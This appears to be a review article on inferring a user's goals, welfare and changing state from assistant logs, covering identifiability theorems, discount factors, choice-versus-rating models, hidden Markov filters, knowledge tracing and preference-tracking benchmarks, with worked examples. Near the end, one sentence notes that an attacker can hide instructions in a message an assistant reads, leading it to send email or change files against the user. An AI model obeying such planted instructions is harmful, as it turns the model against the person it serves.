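The trick works for any behaviour. Starting from any pair that fits, reverse the reward and define a planner −p that treats every reward as its opposite:

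```
(−p)(R) = p(−R)
(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π
```

A user who chooses the best actions for a goal has the same policy as one who has the opposite goal and chooses the worst actions for it. In fact, every possible reward function fits every possible policy, because a planner can ignore the reward and output the policy anyway. Without further assumptions, an assistant acting on a user's behalf therefore has no safe course, because whatever it does, under some reward function it falls short of the best achievable reward by at least half the worst possible shortfall.

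Scientists usually deal with this sort of ambiguity by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs the planner and the reward. Reversing both adds only a few symbols to the program, so simplicity cannot separate a goal from its opposite. The accounts in the table are simpler still, because a short program can build each of them straight from the behaviour. A realistic account has to specify how strong each bias is and when it operates. For example, an irrelevant number can change what people will pay for something, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Preferring simplicity would therefore tend to favour the degenerate accounts over the realistic one.

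Armstrong and Mindermann prove the result for reversed goals, assuming a programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly. They also conjecture that realistic accounts are more complex, and they give qualitative arguments for this.

The theorem shows that our existing beliefs about people, not anything in the log, lead us to reject the idea that programmers systematically choose what they want least. This matters more when both competing accounts are believable. For example, "she values the skill but gives in every morning" and "she does not value the skill" are different pairs of goal and planner that can produce the same choices.

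Armstrong and Mindermann argue that people must share some normative assumptions, meaning beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour, because they judge each other's goals and lapses all the time and often agree. The researchers hope that a few such assumptions, with enough data, would let an observer infer the rest. One attempt they cite starts with a noisily rational planner and adjusts it to fit systematic errors. Others estimate particular biases, such as short-sighted planning, together with the person's preferences.

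For example, suppose the programmer marks some tasks in advance as ones where code and a hint would be equally good for her, and then takes the code on 70% of them. If the marks are accurate, her bias toward code, measured in log-odds, is ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85. On tasks that involve something new to her, she takes the code 60% of the time, which is log-odds of 0.41. Subtracting the bias leaves −0.44, so she values the hint more on those tasks, even though she usually takes the code.

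The correction assumes that code has the same pull on both kinds of task. If she is less inclined to take the code on new tasks, with a pull of only 0.3, the answer changes sign. Armstrong and Mindermann warn that a wrong model of someone's rewards can lead to disastrous decisions made with high confidence.

### Little interest in skill, or little patience

The benefit of a hint comes mostly later, so the programmer's choice also depends on how much weight she gives the future. Economists study such decisions with dynamic discrete choice models, in which the person compares options by:

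```
value of an option = payoff now + β × expected value of the best choice next period
```

The discount factor β measures patience. At β = 1 she counts next year as fully as today, and at β = 0 she ignores it. Suppose that finished code saves her some effort now, and that a hint gives her skill that will be worth something next year. She then acts on the effort saved minus β times the worth of the skill. These illustrative figures all produce the 1.4 estimated from her choices:

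| Programmer | Effort saved now | β | Worth of skill next year | Advantage of code in her choices | Advantage of code with next year at full weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cares little for skill | 2 | 0.6 | 1 | 1.4 | +1 |
| Discounts heavily | 2 | 0.1 | 6 | 1.4 | −4 |
| Ignores the future | 1.4 | 0 | 6 | 1.4 | −4.6 |

All three take the code 80% of the time. If welfare is the total over the whole period, as Δ measures it, the code is good for the woman in the top row and bad for the other two. An estimator who thinks people may discount their own futures as they please would judge the other two differently, but would still need to know β to judge them.

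Magnac and Thesmar prove that the problem is general. Whatever discount factor, distribution of shocks, and present and future utilities for one reference option a researcher assumes, exactly one set of utilities for the remaining options will fit the data. Different assumptions yield different utilities that fit equally well. In particular, as Manski had shown, a model in which a person ignores the future entirely can fit her choices as well as any model in which she looks ahead.

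The need for a reference option limits what we can infer from the programmer's choices. Once she is skilled, her choices can show how much she then prefers code to a hint, but not how much better off she is for being skilled, which is what we most want to know.

Abbring and Daljord (2020) observe that researchers usually fix the discount factor, β, in advance. Komarova, Sanches and colleagues (2018) note that, until recently, most positive results recovered payoffs by assuming that everything else was known. Suppose an analyst fixes β at 0.95 and puts the effort saved at 2. The worth of the skill must then be about 0.63, and code comes out ahead. The analyst's conclusion that the programmer cares little for skill came from the choice of β.

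Magnac and Thesmar also offer a solution, called an exclusion restriction. It requires two situations that differ in their later consequences but not in present value. For example, the programmer might have two equally tedious tasks, one in a language she will use for years and another in a language her company is about to drop. If she asks for hints more often in the language she will keep using, she is giving some weight to the future, and the size of the difference is evidence of how much.

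They prove that such a restriction can determine β if the distribution of the shocks is known and a technical condition holds. But their restriction applies to a composite of today's payoff and part of tomorrow's, so it is harder to defend than the example suggests. Abbring and Daljord show that exclusion restrictions can leave several levels of patience possible. The two tasks would also have to be alike in every other way that matters, and she might ask for hints in the language she will keep simply because she enjoys it more.

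### Restricting which choices count

Bernheim and Rangel ask which choices should guide judgements of welfare, rather than guessing at hidden goals. They describe a choice by the available options and an "ancillary condition", which is a feature of the situation that may affect what the person chooses but that an evaluator treats as irrelevant to welfare. Examples are the order of the options and which one is the default. They say that a person unambiguously chooses x over y if she never picks y when x is available, under any condition the evaluator counts.

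Suppose the programmer chooses code over hints on weekday mornings and hints over code on Sunday evenings. At both times, she chooses code with explanatory comments over the same code without them. Bernheim and Rangel's criterion implies that the comments make her better off, but it does not rank code against hints. Bernheim and Rangel prove that such rankings never form a cycle, and that no other criterion that respects every counted choice ranks more pairs of options.

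The requirement that she never pick y is strict. If she takes hints on one task in five under otherwise identical conditions, the criterion ranks neither option above the other, even though developers often care about this comparison.

The evaluator can get a fuller ranking by discarding some choices. Bernheim and Rangel would discard those in which the person misperceived her options because her attention, memory or forecasts failed. In their example, American visitors to Britain look left, step into the road and get hit by a car from the right, but this doesn't show that they preferred to be hit. To identify such cases, Bernheim and Rangel accept evidence other than choices, such as a simple test of what the person knew. For an assistant, this could mean discarding choices by people who had never found the tutoring mode, or by programmers who said they could rewrite a function and then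 failed when asked to.

This repair deals with mistakes about options and consequences. It does not settle the conflict between the programmer's choices on Monday morning and Sunday evening if she understands her situation at both times. Her distance from the task on Sunday may protect her from lapses of self-control, or it may make her forget how unpleasant it is to be stuck. Bernheim and Rangel hold that patterns of choice alone cannot determine which interpretation is right.

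### Choices that bind the chooser

Some users restrict their own later choices. A programmer might set a daily limit on her requests for finished code, or lock the assistant into a tutoring mode for a month. If she expected always to choose well, she would have no reason to remove an option, so the restriction suggests that she expects to ask for finished code more often than she now wants to. The evidence is stronger if she gives something up for the restriction, such as money or the chance to cancel.

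Bernheim and Rangel argue that the lock she set on Sunday cannot establish which of her choices reflects her real goals. Setting it was itself a choice made at a distance from the task, so it cannot show that such choices deserve more weight. Asking her which choice should count raises the same problem, because her answer would be another choice that may or may not reflect her real goals.

They do use such commitments as a guide in their work on addiction. They cite neuroscientific evidence that addictive substances damage the brain's forecasts of reward when the user encounters cues associated with the drug. That gives them a reason, independent of the commitments, to distrust choices made near those cues. A comparable case for the tutoring lock would need evidence that the morning rush makes the programmer misjudge how receiving finished code affects her skill. If she judges this correctly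 and still wants the code, the lock shows that her Sunday and Monday preferences conflict but doesn't resolve the conflict.

The absence of a lock is weaker evidence. People who do not foresee their lapses have no reason to guard against them, and lapses may harm these people most. Some users will also turn on a tutoring mode because a manager told them to.

### Comparing choices with ratings

Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2025), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, bring in a different kind of data. In their model of a recommendation platform, each item has an enrichment u, the value that the user really wants from it, and a temptation v, its immediate appeal. Both affect what she chooses and how she rates it afterwards, but in different proportions:

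```
choice score = λ_C × u + (1 − λ_C) × v
rating score = λ_F × u + (1 − λ_F) × v
```

The key assumption is that λ_F is larger than λ_C: people give more weight to enrichment when they rate something than when they choose it. Anwar and colleagues reason that rating involves more reflection. With both scores and both weights, there are two equations in two unknowns. If λ_C = 0.25 and λ_F = 0.75, the programmer's scores might work out like this:

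| | Choice score | Rating score | Enrichment | Temptation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finished code | 5 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| Hint | 3 | 5 | 6 | 2 |

She chooses the code and rates the hint more highly, and the model attributes the difference to temptation.

If she rates in a rush of relief and chooses with some care, the assumption is backwards. With the weights swapped, so that λ_C = 0.75 and λ_F = 0.25, the same scores give an enrichment of 6 for the code and 2 for the hint. The swap exchanges the two columns, so a system that assumed the original order would steer her towards what tempts her and label it enriching, and it could not detect the error from the scores. If the two weights are equal, ratings repeat the information in choices, and the equations cannot separate u from v.

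Even when the weights are in the right order, their sizes affect the result. The junior programmer from the beginning chooses code and gives it a thumbs-up, so code might lead hints by 4 points in her choice score and by 1 point in her rating score. If enrichment has a weight of 0.25 in choices and 0.75 in ratings, hints are more enriching by half a point. If ratings reflect enrichment alone (λ_F = 1), code is more enriching by a whole point. The model leaves open the empirical question of whether a thumbs-up given in the first minute reflects anything lasting.

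Anwar and colleagues jointly estimate the weights and the features of users and items from records of what users saw, chose and rated. Recommending an enriching item does no good if the user ignores it, so the system must also account for what users might do elsewhere. One of the three researchers, for example, once rented *Lawrence of Arabia*, which runs for nearly four hours, and returned it unwatched after four months. Their system recommends the item with the highest expected enrichment after allowing for the chance that the user will choose something else. The researchers assume that the appeal of outside alternatives follows a normal distribution and is unrelated to how enriching they are, and that surveys can measure their average enrichment. Similarly, a programmer using an assistant that offers only hints may ignore them if a rival assistant will write the code.

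In simulations with 1,000 users and 250 items, the system gave users more enrichment than recommenders based on clicks, ratings, pure enrichment or pure temptation, even when it had to estimate everything from past behaviour. But Anwar and colleagues drew the weights so that λ_F was usually near 0.75 and λ_C near 0.25, and redrew them whenever λ_F fell below λ_C, so the simulations show only that the method works when its main assumption is true.

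Their test on MovieLens, a collection of 32 million film ratings, used real ratings but simulated clicks, because the dataset does not record which films people were shown but did not choose. They assumed that temptation did not affect the ratings, fitted their model to the data, and treated the fitted model as the truth about the users when comparing recommenders. Their system again did better than the others, but because of that assumption, the comparison could not have revealed that ratings track temptation.

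### When users choose in order to teach the system

So far, the programmer has chosen code or a hint for its own sake. If the system learns from her choices, she may also consider how each choice will affect what it offers next. Shirali calculates what a user gives up by choosing this way. In Shirali's model, much as in Kleinberg and colleagues', the user's system 2 decides whether to engage with an item and her system 1 decides for how long. The AI system optimizes for long engagement and updates its estimate of what kind of user she is by observing whether she engages.

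One of Shirali's examples is a chatbot that charges for each call. Students benefit from long, educational conversations, while an engineer wants a quick answer. Suppose the engineer gets 10 units from a quick answer and 8 from a lesson, but lessons hold her longer. If most users are students, the system will start with lessons. She can correct it by refusing one, which costs her 8 units now and, in the simplest case, brings her quick answers from then on. Let γ be the weight she gives each interaction relative to the one before. Refusing is worthwhile if:

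```
γ × 10 / (1 − γ)  >  8 / (1 − γ)
```

This requires γ to be above 0.8. Shirali expresses the result as a horizon, 1/(1 − γ), which must exceed 5 interactions here. If a lesson were worth 9 units to the engineer, the horizon would have to exceed 10 interactions, because she would give up more now to gain less each time later. An engineer with a shorter horizon accepts every lesson, and the system never learns that she wanted something else.

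Shirali also considers a button that only signals disinterest and is slightly inconvenient to press. If pressing it lowers the engineer's payoff by 1 unit and lessons last twice as long as quick answers, the necessary horizon falls from 5 interactions to 3.5. Shirali assumes that users know what each answer is worth to them and that the system has access to their strategies, and did not test the model on real users.

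The engineer's goals are hard to infer from her choices whether or not she is patient. If she is impatient, she accepts lessons and her record looks like a student's. If she is patient, she refuses a lesson worth 8 units to her, and in a logit model that compares lessons with no answer, her refusal would count as evidence that the lesson had negative value for her. The button would make her goals easier to infer, because her only gain from pressing it is a change in what the system offers her.

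## Tracking a hidden user state over time

People change over a year of using an assistant. A programmer may ask for finished code in January because she learns from reading it, and in June because she can no longer manage without it. To track these changes, researchers use models that assume the user is in some hidden state at each point in time, and that each state makes certain observations more likely.

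The simplest of these is the hidden Markov model, which has three parts:

- The starting belief gives the probability of each state before any data arrive.
- The transition rule gives the probability of moving from one state to another in a single step.
- The observation rule gives the probability of each observation in each state.

"Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the current one. The model also assumes that each observation depends only on the user's state at that moment.

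### Three requests for finished code

Suppose a programmer is either gaining independence or becoming reliant on the assistant, and we initially assign each possibility a probability of 0.5. She stays in the same state from one request to the next with probability 0.9. She asks for finished code with probability 0.4 if she is gaining independence and 0.7 if she is becoming reliant.

Let B be the probability that she is becoming reliant, given her record so far. Each request changes B in two steps, and together these make up a filter:

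```
predict:  B′ = 0.9 × B + 0.1 × (1 − B)
update:   B  = 0.7 × B′ / (0.7 × B′ + 0.4 × (1 − B′))
```

The prediction allows for the chance that she has switched since her last request. The update is Bayes' rule, applied here to a request for finished code. After the first such request, B is 0.35/(0.35 + 0.20), or 0.64. Two more give the following:

| Request | B before | B after | B after, probabilities swapped |
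|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.21 |

If her fourth request is for something else, B falls to 0.58. If she keeps asking for finished code, B levels off at 0.875, because there is always some chance that she switched recently.

The last column assumes that skilled users delegate more, perhaps because they know what to ask for and can check the result quickly. A request for finished code then has probability 0.7 among programmers gaining independence and 0.4 among those becoming reliant. The same three requests now make reliance unlikely. The arithmetic is correct in both cases, so which conclusion to believe depends on which observation rule is right.

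The filter also treats every request as independent evidence, even when several come from the same task. If she asks three times because the first two answers contained the same bug, B still rises to 0.79.

### Knowledge tracing in tutoring software

Designers of tutoring software avoid the problem of direction by asking questions that have right answers. Their standard method, Bayesian knowledge tracing, dates from 1994. *StanBKT* (Pradhan, Pei and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a hidden Markov model whose two states are whether or not a student has mastered a skill. A student without the skill learns it with some probability at each step. A student who has the skill may slip and answer wrongly, and one who lacks it may guess correctly.

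For example, if the belief in mastery is 0.5, the slip probability is 0.1 and the guess probability is 0.2, a correct answer raises the belief to 0.45/(0.45 + 0.10), or 0.82, and a wrong answer lowers it to 0.11. A correct answer counts in favour of mastery whenever students who know the skill answer correctly more often than students who don't.

An AI assistant can remove the difference between how often skilled and unskilled students answer correctly. If a student who lacks the skill can paste in an answer that is right 90% of the time, the guess probability is 0.9, the same as the chance that a skilled student answers correctly. A correct answer then leaves the estimated probability that the student has the skill at 0.5. The tutoring system would need to know when the student had help. Pradhan and colleagues cite a 2008 study that modelled help in a reading tutor and found that help increased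 the rate of learning and also affected immediate performance through guessing.

The original model also assumes that students never forget a skill once they have learned it, as *A Survey of Knowledge Tracing* (2021) explains, so it can't represent a programmer whose skill declines through reliance on an assistant. Later versions add a probability of forgetting. Others replace the two states with a neural network's internal representation, which predicts answers more accurately but which people can't interpret. Pradhan and colleagues report that this advantage in accuracy shrinks on several datasets once the original model allows forgetting.

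*Identifiability of a dissipative knowledge-dynamics model* (2026) reports that knowledge tracing is still used in production. The paper criticizes the versions that include forgetting because researchers add it to improve the fit and typically don't test whether their data could recover the true forgetting rate.

### Fitted states have no names

In practice, researchers usually estimate the model's probabilities from many users' records by expectation-maximisation, which alternates between two steps. The algorithm starts from guessed parameters and computes the probability of each state on each day, using the whole record, including later days. It then re-estimates each parameter as a share weighted by those state probabilities. If the probabilities of state 1 add up to 60 over 100 days, and 42 of that total falls on days with a request for finished code, the new probability of such a request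 in state 1 is 42/60, or 0.7. The algorithm repeats both steps until the probability of the records stops rising.

This procedure returns "state 1" and "state 2" but doesn't identify which one is "reliant". In the worked example, the probability of three requests for finished code in a row is 0.194 under both the original observation rule and the swapped one. Every possible log is equally probable under the two rules, because swapping the two probabilities only exchanges the states' names. The names have to come from outside the log, for instance from an anchor like an unaided skill test. Even with the names settled, logs determine the parameters only under further conditions.

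*Treatment Effect Modification by Latent Classes* (Lan, Kallus and Chou, 2026), by researchers at Netflix, applies a model of this kind on a large scale. It uses viewing histories to infer moods, such as looking for something new or returning to a favourite, and tests whether the effects of a new recommendation system vary with mood. In a randomised test, every variant had significantly positive effects on users in a heavy-engagement state, but there was little evidence of benefit for less active users or those inclined to rewatch.

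Lan and colleagues also show why it is a mistake to label each user with their most likely state and treat the label as fact. Suppose a tutoring mode raises unaided test scores by 10 points for reliant programmers but has no effect on independent ones. If the two groups are equally large and the labels are right 80% of the time in each, programmers labelled reliant will gain 8 points on average and those labelled independent will gain 2, so the difference between the groups will appear to be 6 points instead of 10.

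The method recovers the 10 and the 0 by working backwards from the probabilities. It needs those probabilities to vary enough between users, and it assumes that the effect within a state does not depend on anything else in the user's history. It also assumes that the hidden Markov model is correct, including the number of states.

### When the answer changes the user

In a hidden Markov model, the programmer's state changes by itself. A partially observed Markov decision process adds the assistant's actions, which can affect the next state, and a reward that the assistant tries to accumulate. Using the formulation in Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2025), in *More Than Irrational*, the belief in state s after action a and observation o is proportional to:

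```
O(o | s) × Σ over s′ of [ T(s | s′, a) × previous belief in s′ ]
```

O is the observation rule, and T is the transition rule, which now depends on the action a. The assistant chooses each action based on its current belief, considering both the immediate reward and the states the action may lead to.

Suppose finished code and hints affect the programmer as follows:

| Assistant gives | Reliant user stays reliant | Independent user becomes reliant |
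|---|---|---|
| Finished code | 0.95 | 0.20 |
| Hint | 0.80 | 0.05 |

With the original observation rule, three requests for finished code now raise the estimated probability of reliance to 0.87 if the assistant answered the earlier requests with code, and to 0.68 if it answered them with hints.

This model can also estimate Δ, the difference in welfare between two ways of assisting. In the long run, 80% of users who always receive code will be reliant, compared with 20% of those who always receive hints. If a month is worth 10 units to an independent user and 6 to a reliant one, average monthly welfare is 6.8 units with code and 9.2 with hints, so it is 2.4 units lower with code.

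To get this result, someone had to supply the value of each state and both rows of the table. If an assistant has always answered with code, its logs contain no evidence about the row for hints. If it gave hints only to users who asked for them, those users may already have differed from the rest.

### Holding back help

*When not to help* (Steyvers and Mayer, 2025) uses a partially observed decision process to work out when an assistant should stay silent. The hidden state is the user's engagement, meaning the probability that she follows the assistant's advice.

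In the main simulation, the user always gets familiar tasks right by herself but gets unfamiliar ones right only 30% of the time. The assistant's advice is always correct. If she would have been right anyway, the advice lowers her probability of following the next piece of advice by 30%. The probability moves 30% of the way towards 1 if the advice saves her from a mistake or if she makes a mistake on her own.

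Three redundant warnings reduce the probability from 1 to 0.34. If an unfamiliar task comes next, her chance of getting it right with advice is 54%, when it would have been 100% without those warnings. The planned policy mostly gives advice on unfamiliar tasks and withholds it on familiar ones. In one illustrative run of 100 tasks, the user made 91% of her decisions correctly under this policy, compared with 85% when the assistant always advised her and 77% when it never did. In broader simulations with the same parameter values, the figures were 86.6%, 83.6% and 65.1%. The advantage disappeared when the user got only 70% or 80% of familiar tasks right, because the best policy was then to advise every time.

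Steyvers and Mayer did not test these assumptions on people. Their model also treats the user's accuracy without advice as constant, so she never becomes more or less capable. The assistant withholds some advice so that she will keep listening, and its reward includes decisions she gets right only because of its advice. A user could therefore score highly while remaining unable to do unfamiliar tasks alone.

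*Proximal State Nudging* (2026) presents a method that accounts for changes in skill. It guides people towards situations where they can learn while maintaining good performance on the task. The method is designed for shared control of physical tasks, and its motivating examples include performance driving and surgical training. In these settings, an instructor can observe skill far more directly than a chat assistant can.

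### Inferring a user's memory limits

An assistant may also need to infer a fixed trait of the user, such as how quickly she forgets. Zhu and colleagues simulated users who look at an object in one room, walk down a corridor, then must pick the exit marked with the same object. At each step, every memory of the object disappears with probability θ. Users choose the best action given what they still remember.

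Different values of θ produce recognisably different behaviour. With perfect memory, the user looks once and walks to the correct exit. At θ = 0.4 she takes several looks before leaving, and at 0.7 she goes back to check. With no memory, she guesses without looking.

The assistant infers θ with a particle filter, which keeps many candidate values and, for each one, many simulations of what the user might remember. Each time the user moves, the filter gives more weight to the candidates that made that move likely. The average error fell by 90% within 45 steps. In one example, where the true value was 0.4, the estimate hovered between 0.4 and 0.6 for a while because the two values can lead to similar actions.

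Zhu and colleagues then let the assistant stay silent, remind the user of what she had seen, or tell her where to go, and penalized more direct help more heavily. It learned to stay silent with users who had good memories and to give directions to those who would immediately forget a reminder.

Armstrong and Mindermann proved that behaviour alone cannot separate goals from failings, but their theorem does not rule out this inference, because the assistant already knows what the user wants, how the maze works and what form her forgetting takes. It has to estimate only one number. The simulated users also follow exactly the model that the assistant uses to interpret them. With a real programmer, the assistant would not know the goal either, and if she asked for the same function twice, she might have forgotten it or not thought it worth remembering.

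### A skipped survey as evidence

*Causal DAG-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term Physical Activity Maintenance* (Liu, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes a hidden-state model designed for a trial with heart patients. Twice a day, an app decides whether to suggest physical activity. It aims to make exercise feel better to the patient, who reports how it feels in a weekly survey. Too many suggestions may annoy her, so the model also tracks how useful she finds the app each week, a hidden quantity called perceived utility.

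This is a state-space model, which is like a hidden Markov model except that the state here can take any value on a scale. Each week's perceived utility depends on the previous week's value and on how much the patient viewed the app, wore her activity tracker and completed daily check-ins. Perceived utility in turn affects those behaviours, whether she completes the weekly survey and how she rates the app in it.

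Liu and colleagues treat a missing survey as an observation, whereas analysts often drop it. Suppose, in a simplified version, that patients who find the app useful complete 80% of weekly surveys and other patients complete 40%. If a patient is equally likely to be in either group, a skipped survey lowers the probability that the patient finds the app useful from 0.5 to 0.1/(0.1 + 0.3), or 0.25. Dropping skipped surveys would leave ratings that come disproportionately from satisfied patients.

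This depends on why patients skip the survey. Liu and colleagues assume that, given perceived utility and the earlier history, whether a patient completes the survey is unrelated to how exercise feels to them. If a painful week puts someone off both exercise and surveys, the model will wrongly attribute this to the app.

They also had to give the hidden state a scale and a direction, so they fixed its first value at 2 and used weak penalties to favour solutions in which higher perceived utility goes with more page views, tracker wear and check-ins. These choices help justify the name "perceived utility", but a patient who keeps opening the app because she can't find her step count will look like one who values the app.

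Liu and colleagues estimated the model from 28 participants in an earlier 12-week trial. For everyday use in the new trial, they reduced it to a weighted sum:

| Signal | Weight |
|---|---|
| Daily check-ins completed | 0.905 |
| App page views | 0.318 |
| Tracker wear | 0.232 |
| Last week's estimate | 0.119 |
| Weekly survey completed | 0 |
| Weekly ratings of the app | 0 |

The researchers explain the two zeros by saying that the daily signals already contain the information in the weekly survey. They had also ruled out negative weights, so where the weight is zero, the true relationship could be negative. Either way, two patients who use the app equally will get the same estimate, even if one calls it useless and the other calls it excellent. The ratings did help to fit the fuller model, but in the trial, the estimate of perceived utility will measure use.

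The simulated versions of the 28 participants reproduced their recorded behaviour well, with 97.7% of the use-related measurements inside the model's 95% intervals. This does not test the model's estimate of perceived utility, because the researchers have no independent measure of it. In simulations of the planned 36-week trial, the basic learning algorithm did no better than sending suggestions at random. It did better only when Liu and colleagues also divided each week's reward among the individual decisions, and the gain was small unless the suggestions had large effects. The trial was due to start in autumn 2026.

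### Preferences that change without an announcement

A language model can also track a user without any explicit state, by reading the whole history of their conversations. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) points out that this is hard to test because real conversations don't show when a preference changed, and one history can fit several different sequences of states. It therefore starts by generating a sequence of preferences for each of 360 simulated users, then generates six months of conversations from that sequence.

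In one example, a user likes philosophical discussion through probing questions. After she becomes a chief executive, she prefers direct frameworks, but the conversation about her promotion doesn't mention this change in preference. When she asks whether it is better to be respected or liked, the language model has to choose from five replies the one that suits her current preference. When a preference has changed, one of the replies usually suits the old preference.

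The best of 25 models, Claude Opus 4.5, answered 52.8% of the 4,245 questions correctly. Ten scored below the 20% expected from guessing, which was possible because Li and colleagues kept only questions that five models had answered wrongly without the history. All 25 did worse on changed preferences than on unchanged ones, by an average of only 2.7 percentage points. The outdated option made up 29.2% of wrong answers, compared with 25% if they had been spread evenly. Failure to update therefore can't explain most of the errors in the main test.

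Li and colleagues isolated that failure better in a smaller experiment. They asked two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, 200 questions about changed preferences and gave them only the relevant conversations. GPT-6 Astra scored 27% and Gemini 4 Argon 58%, no better than with the full history. Adding one sentence in which the user stated the change raised their scores by 22 and 11 points, respectively. The models could use a new preference when the user stated it, but often failed to infer it from the user's circumstances.

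Searching the history for relevant passages made the results worse. A standard keyword search found the conversation about the life event for 18.5% of questions, slightly less often than a random selection of the same size would have. Someone describing a promotion doesn't mention how she likes philosophical questions answered, so the conversation and the question share no wording for a similarity-based search to match.

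To set the rate of preference change in their simulations, Li and colleagues surveyed 160 people over 13 weeks about their preferences before and after events they had planned. Only 17.5% of events were followed by a large change in two or more of the six preferences that the person had linked to the event. So if an assistant has evidence only of a promotion, it should usually still assign most of the probability to the old preference. But many of the simulated users also express the new preference in later conversations, often more frequently than the old one. A filter would have counted those later remarks as evidence, but the models' choices hardly depended on how often each preference appeared.

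Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *STALE*, found a similar weakness with facts about users' lives. In one example, a user who cycles to work later mentions a broken leg, and the assistant has to avoid recommending the bicycle. The best system they evaluated got 55.2% of such questions right. Systems often retrieved the new information but failed to act on it, for instance by accepting a question that assumed the old situation still held.

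### The observation ceiling

A better model can make more use of a history, but no model can find information about the user that the history does not contain. Talebirad and colleagues express this limit with mutual information, written I(S; H), which measures in bits how much knowing the history H reduces uncertainty about the user's state S. H includes everything the assistant has observed about her, as well as which data sources she had connected. The amount that the history and the action A together reveal about S can be split in two ways:

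```
I(S; H, A) = I(S; H) + I(S; A | H)
I(S; H, A) = I(S; A) + I(S; H | A)
```

The assistant computes its action from the history, so for anyone who already has the history, the action reveals nothing more about the user. This makes I(S; A | H) zero. Mutual information is never negative, so I(S; H | A) is at least zero. Setting the two lines equal gives:

```
I(S; A) = I(S; H) − I(S; H | A) ≤ I(S; H)
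```

The assistant's action therefore can't carry more information about the user's state than the history does. This is a case of the data processing inequality. The same limit applies to an estimate of her welfare computed from that history.

In the worked filter, the programmer is equally likely to be in either of two states, so the assistant starts with 1 bit of uncertainty. With the original probabilities of 0.4 and 0.7, her first request provides only 0.067 bits of information about her state. An assistant that gives everyone the same answer uses none of this information. One that gives hints to people who ask for finished code, and code to everyone else, uses all of it. So does one that does the reverse, because mutual information measures how closely the assistant's actions depend on the user's state, not whether they help her. Talebirad and colleagues make the same distinction.

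They also caution that the inequality is only an upper bound. To find out whether a particular assistant lacks information, they propose testing it with different amounts of personal context, from none to a combination of profile, recent logs and calendar. Results from HorizonBench suggest that missing data is not always the main problem, because much of the needed information was already available. In a check on 60 of its questions, human annotators saw the old preference and the user's messages about the life event, and a majority identified the intended new preference for 86.7% of the questions.

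### Connecting email, calendars and sensors

For other questions, the chat history does contain too little information. The junior programmer's record doesn't show whether she rewrites the code in her editor. Suppose that programmers gaining independence rewrite a piece of code before using it 60% of the time, and those becoming reliant do so 10% of the time. If the assistant can see the editor and she rewrites the third piece, the probability that she is becoming reliant falls from 0.79 to 0.39. Under the swapped observation rule, it falls from 0.21 to 0.04. The two rules led to opposite conclusions from her requests alone, but once the rewrite is included, she is probably gaining independence under both.

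Among other sources, a calendar could show that she had a meeting in five minutes when she accepted the finished code, and her email might show a deadline. Talebirad and colleagues suggest comparing a person's stated priorities with how she spends her time, and considering her deadlines together with health tracker data showing a bad night's sleep. They also note that a calendar may show a scheduling conflict but little about motivation. An assistant also shouldn't assume that she wants whatever she usually does, because it might then reinforce habits she is trying to break.

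These sources also expose far more of the user's life. A user who shares sleep data may not expect the assistant to infer an illness from it, and a data breach could reveal that inference along with the raw data. Talebirad and colleagues argue that such inferences need the same protection as the data behind them, and that users should be able to correct or delete them. Email and audio recordings also include other people, who haven't consented. An attacker can also hide instructions in a message the assistant reads. If the assistant can send email or change files, those instructions may lead it to act against the user.

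Users can limit the risk by choosing which sources to connect, but their choices also affect the data. Someone who gets a bad recommendation may disconnect her calendar, so there is less data just when the assistant starts to fail her. Talebirad and colleagues tested their prototype on one team member for six months, using written logs and, later, calendar and financial data. There were 24 daily logs in January, 9 in February and 12 in March, then about one a day in May and June. They say the later rise is consistent with growing usefulness, but that one person's record can't establish the cause. The low count in February could mean that the user was busy, needed less help, or found the plans too poor to be worth reporting on.

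## Why the same records can fit opposite conclusions

A gap in one person's logs can have several explanations, and a researcher could not tell which is right by collecting more logs of the same kind. Choosing between the explanations requires knowing why they all fit the same records, because that determines what other data to collect.

### Groups without names

Suppose a company assumes that its assistant leaves some users better off and others worse off. It has two yes/no signals for each user: whether she gave a thumbs-up, and whether she came back the next week. In its records, 40% of users did both, 20% only gave a thumbs-up, 20% only came back, and 20% did neither. If the two signals are independent within each group, all of these accounts fit exactly:

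| Share better off | Rate of each signal among the better off | Rate of each signal among the worse off |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100% | 50% |
| 50% | 80% | 40% |
| 80% | 70% | 20% |

Two yes/no signals give only three independent numbers, because the four shares must add up to 100%. The model has five unknowns: the size of one group, and the rate of each signal in each group. With a third signal, there are seven independent numbers and seven unknowns. Suppose the company also records whether each user saved an answer, and that saving occurs at the same rate in each group as the other two signals. Any pair of signals still produces the same four shares however many users are better off, but the proportion of users who show all three signals is 30.0% if 20% of users are better off, 28.8% if half are, and 27.6% if 80% are. These differences are small, so the company would need roughly 6,000 users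 to distinguish 28.8% from 27.6%.

Allman, Matias and Rhodes (2009) give the general result in *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables*. With exactly two groups, three yes/no signals determine each group's size and all the rates, provided the signals are independent within each group and each is more common in one group than in the other. With more groups, the data can fail to determine the unknowns even when there are more independent numbers than unknowns, as happens with three groups and four signals, where there are 15 independent numbers and 14 unknowns. Five signals are enough for three or four groups, except for a negligible set of parameter values.

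The theorem identifies the groups only up to their names. Swapping the names leaves the probability of the records unchanged, as it does with the fitted states of a hidden Markov model, so the company still needs an anchor. In the last row of the table, the 80% who show each signal more often could be better off. They could also be worse off, and come back gratefully because they can no longer manage alone.

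Signals from a single conversation rarely meet the independence condition. A thumbs-up, a thank-you and a saved answer may all depend on how hard the task was. Suppose the assistant benefits every user equally, but half of them bring easy tasks that day. Easy tasks produce each signal 80% of the time, and hard ones 40%. The records then match the middle row of the table. The model correctly finds two groups, which differ only in task difficulty, but the company would conclude that half its users are worse off.

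Signals are more likely to be independent if they come from separate occasions and methods, for example a colleague's review, a test during an outage of the assistant, and the user's own report some months later. Even these can share a cause, since a cheerful user may both report more benefit and get kinder reviews.

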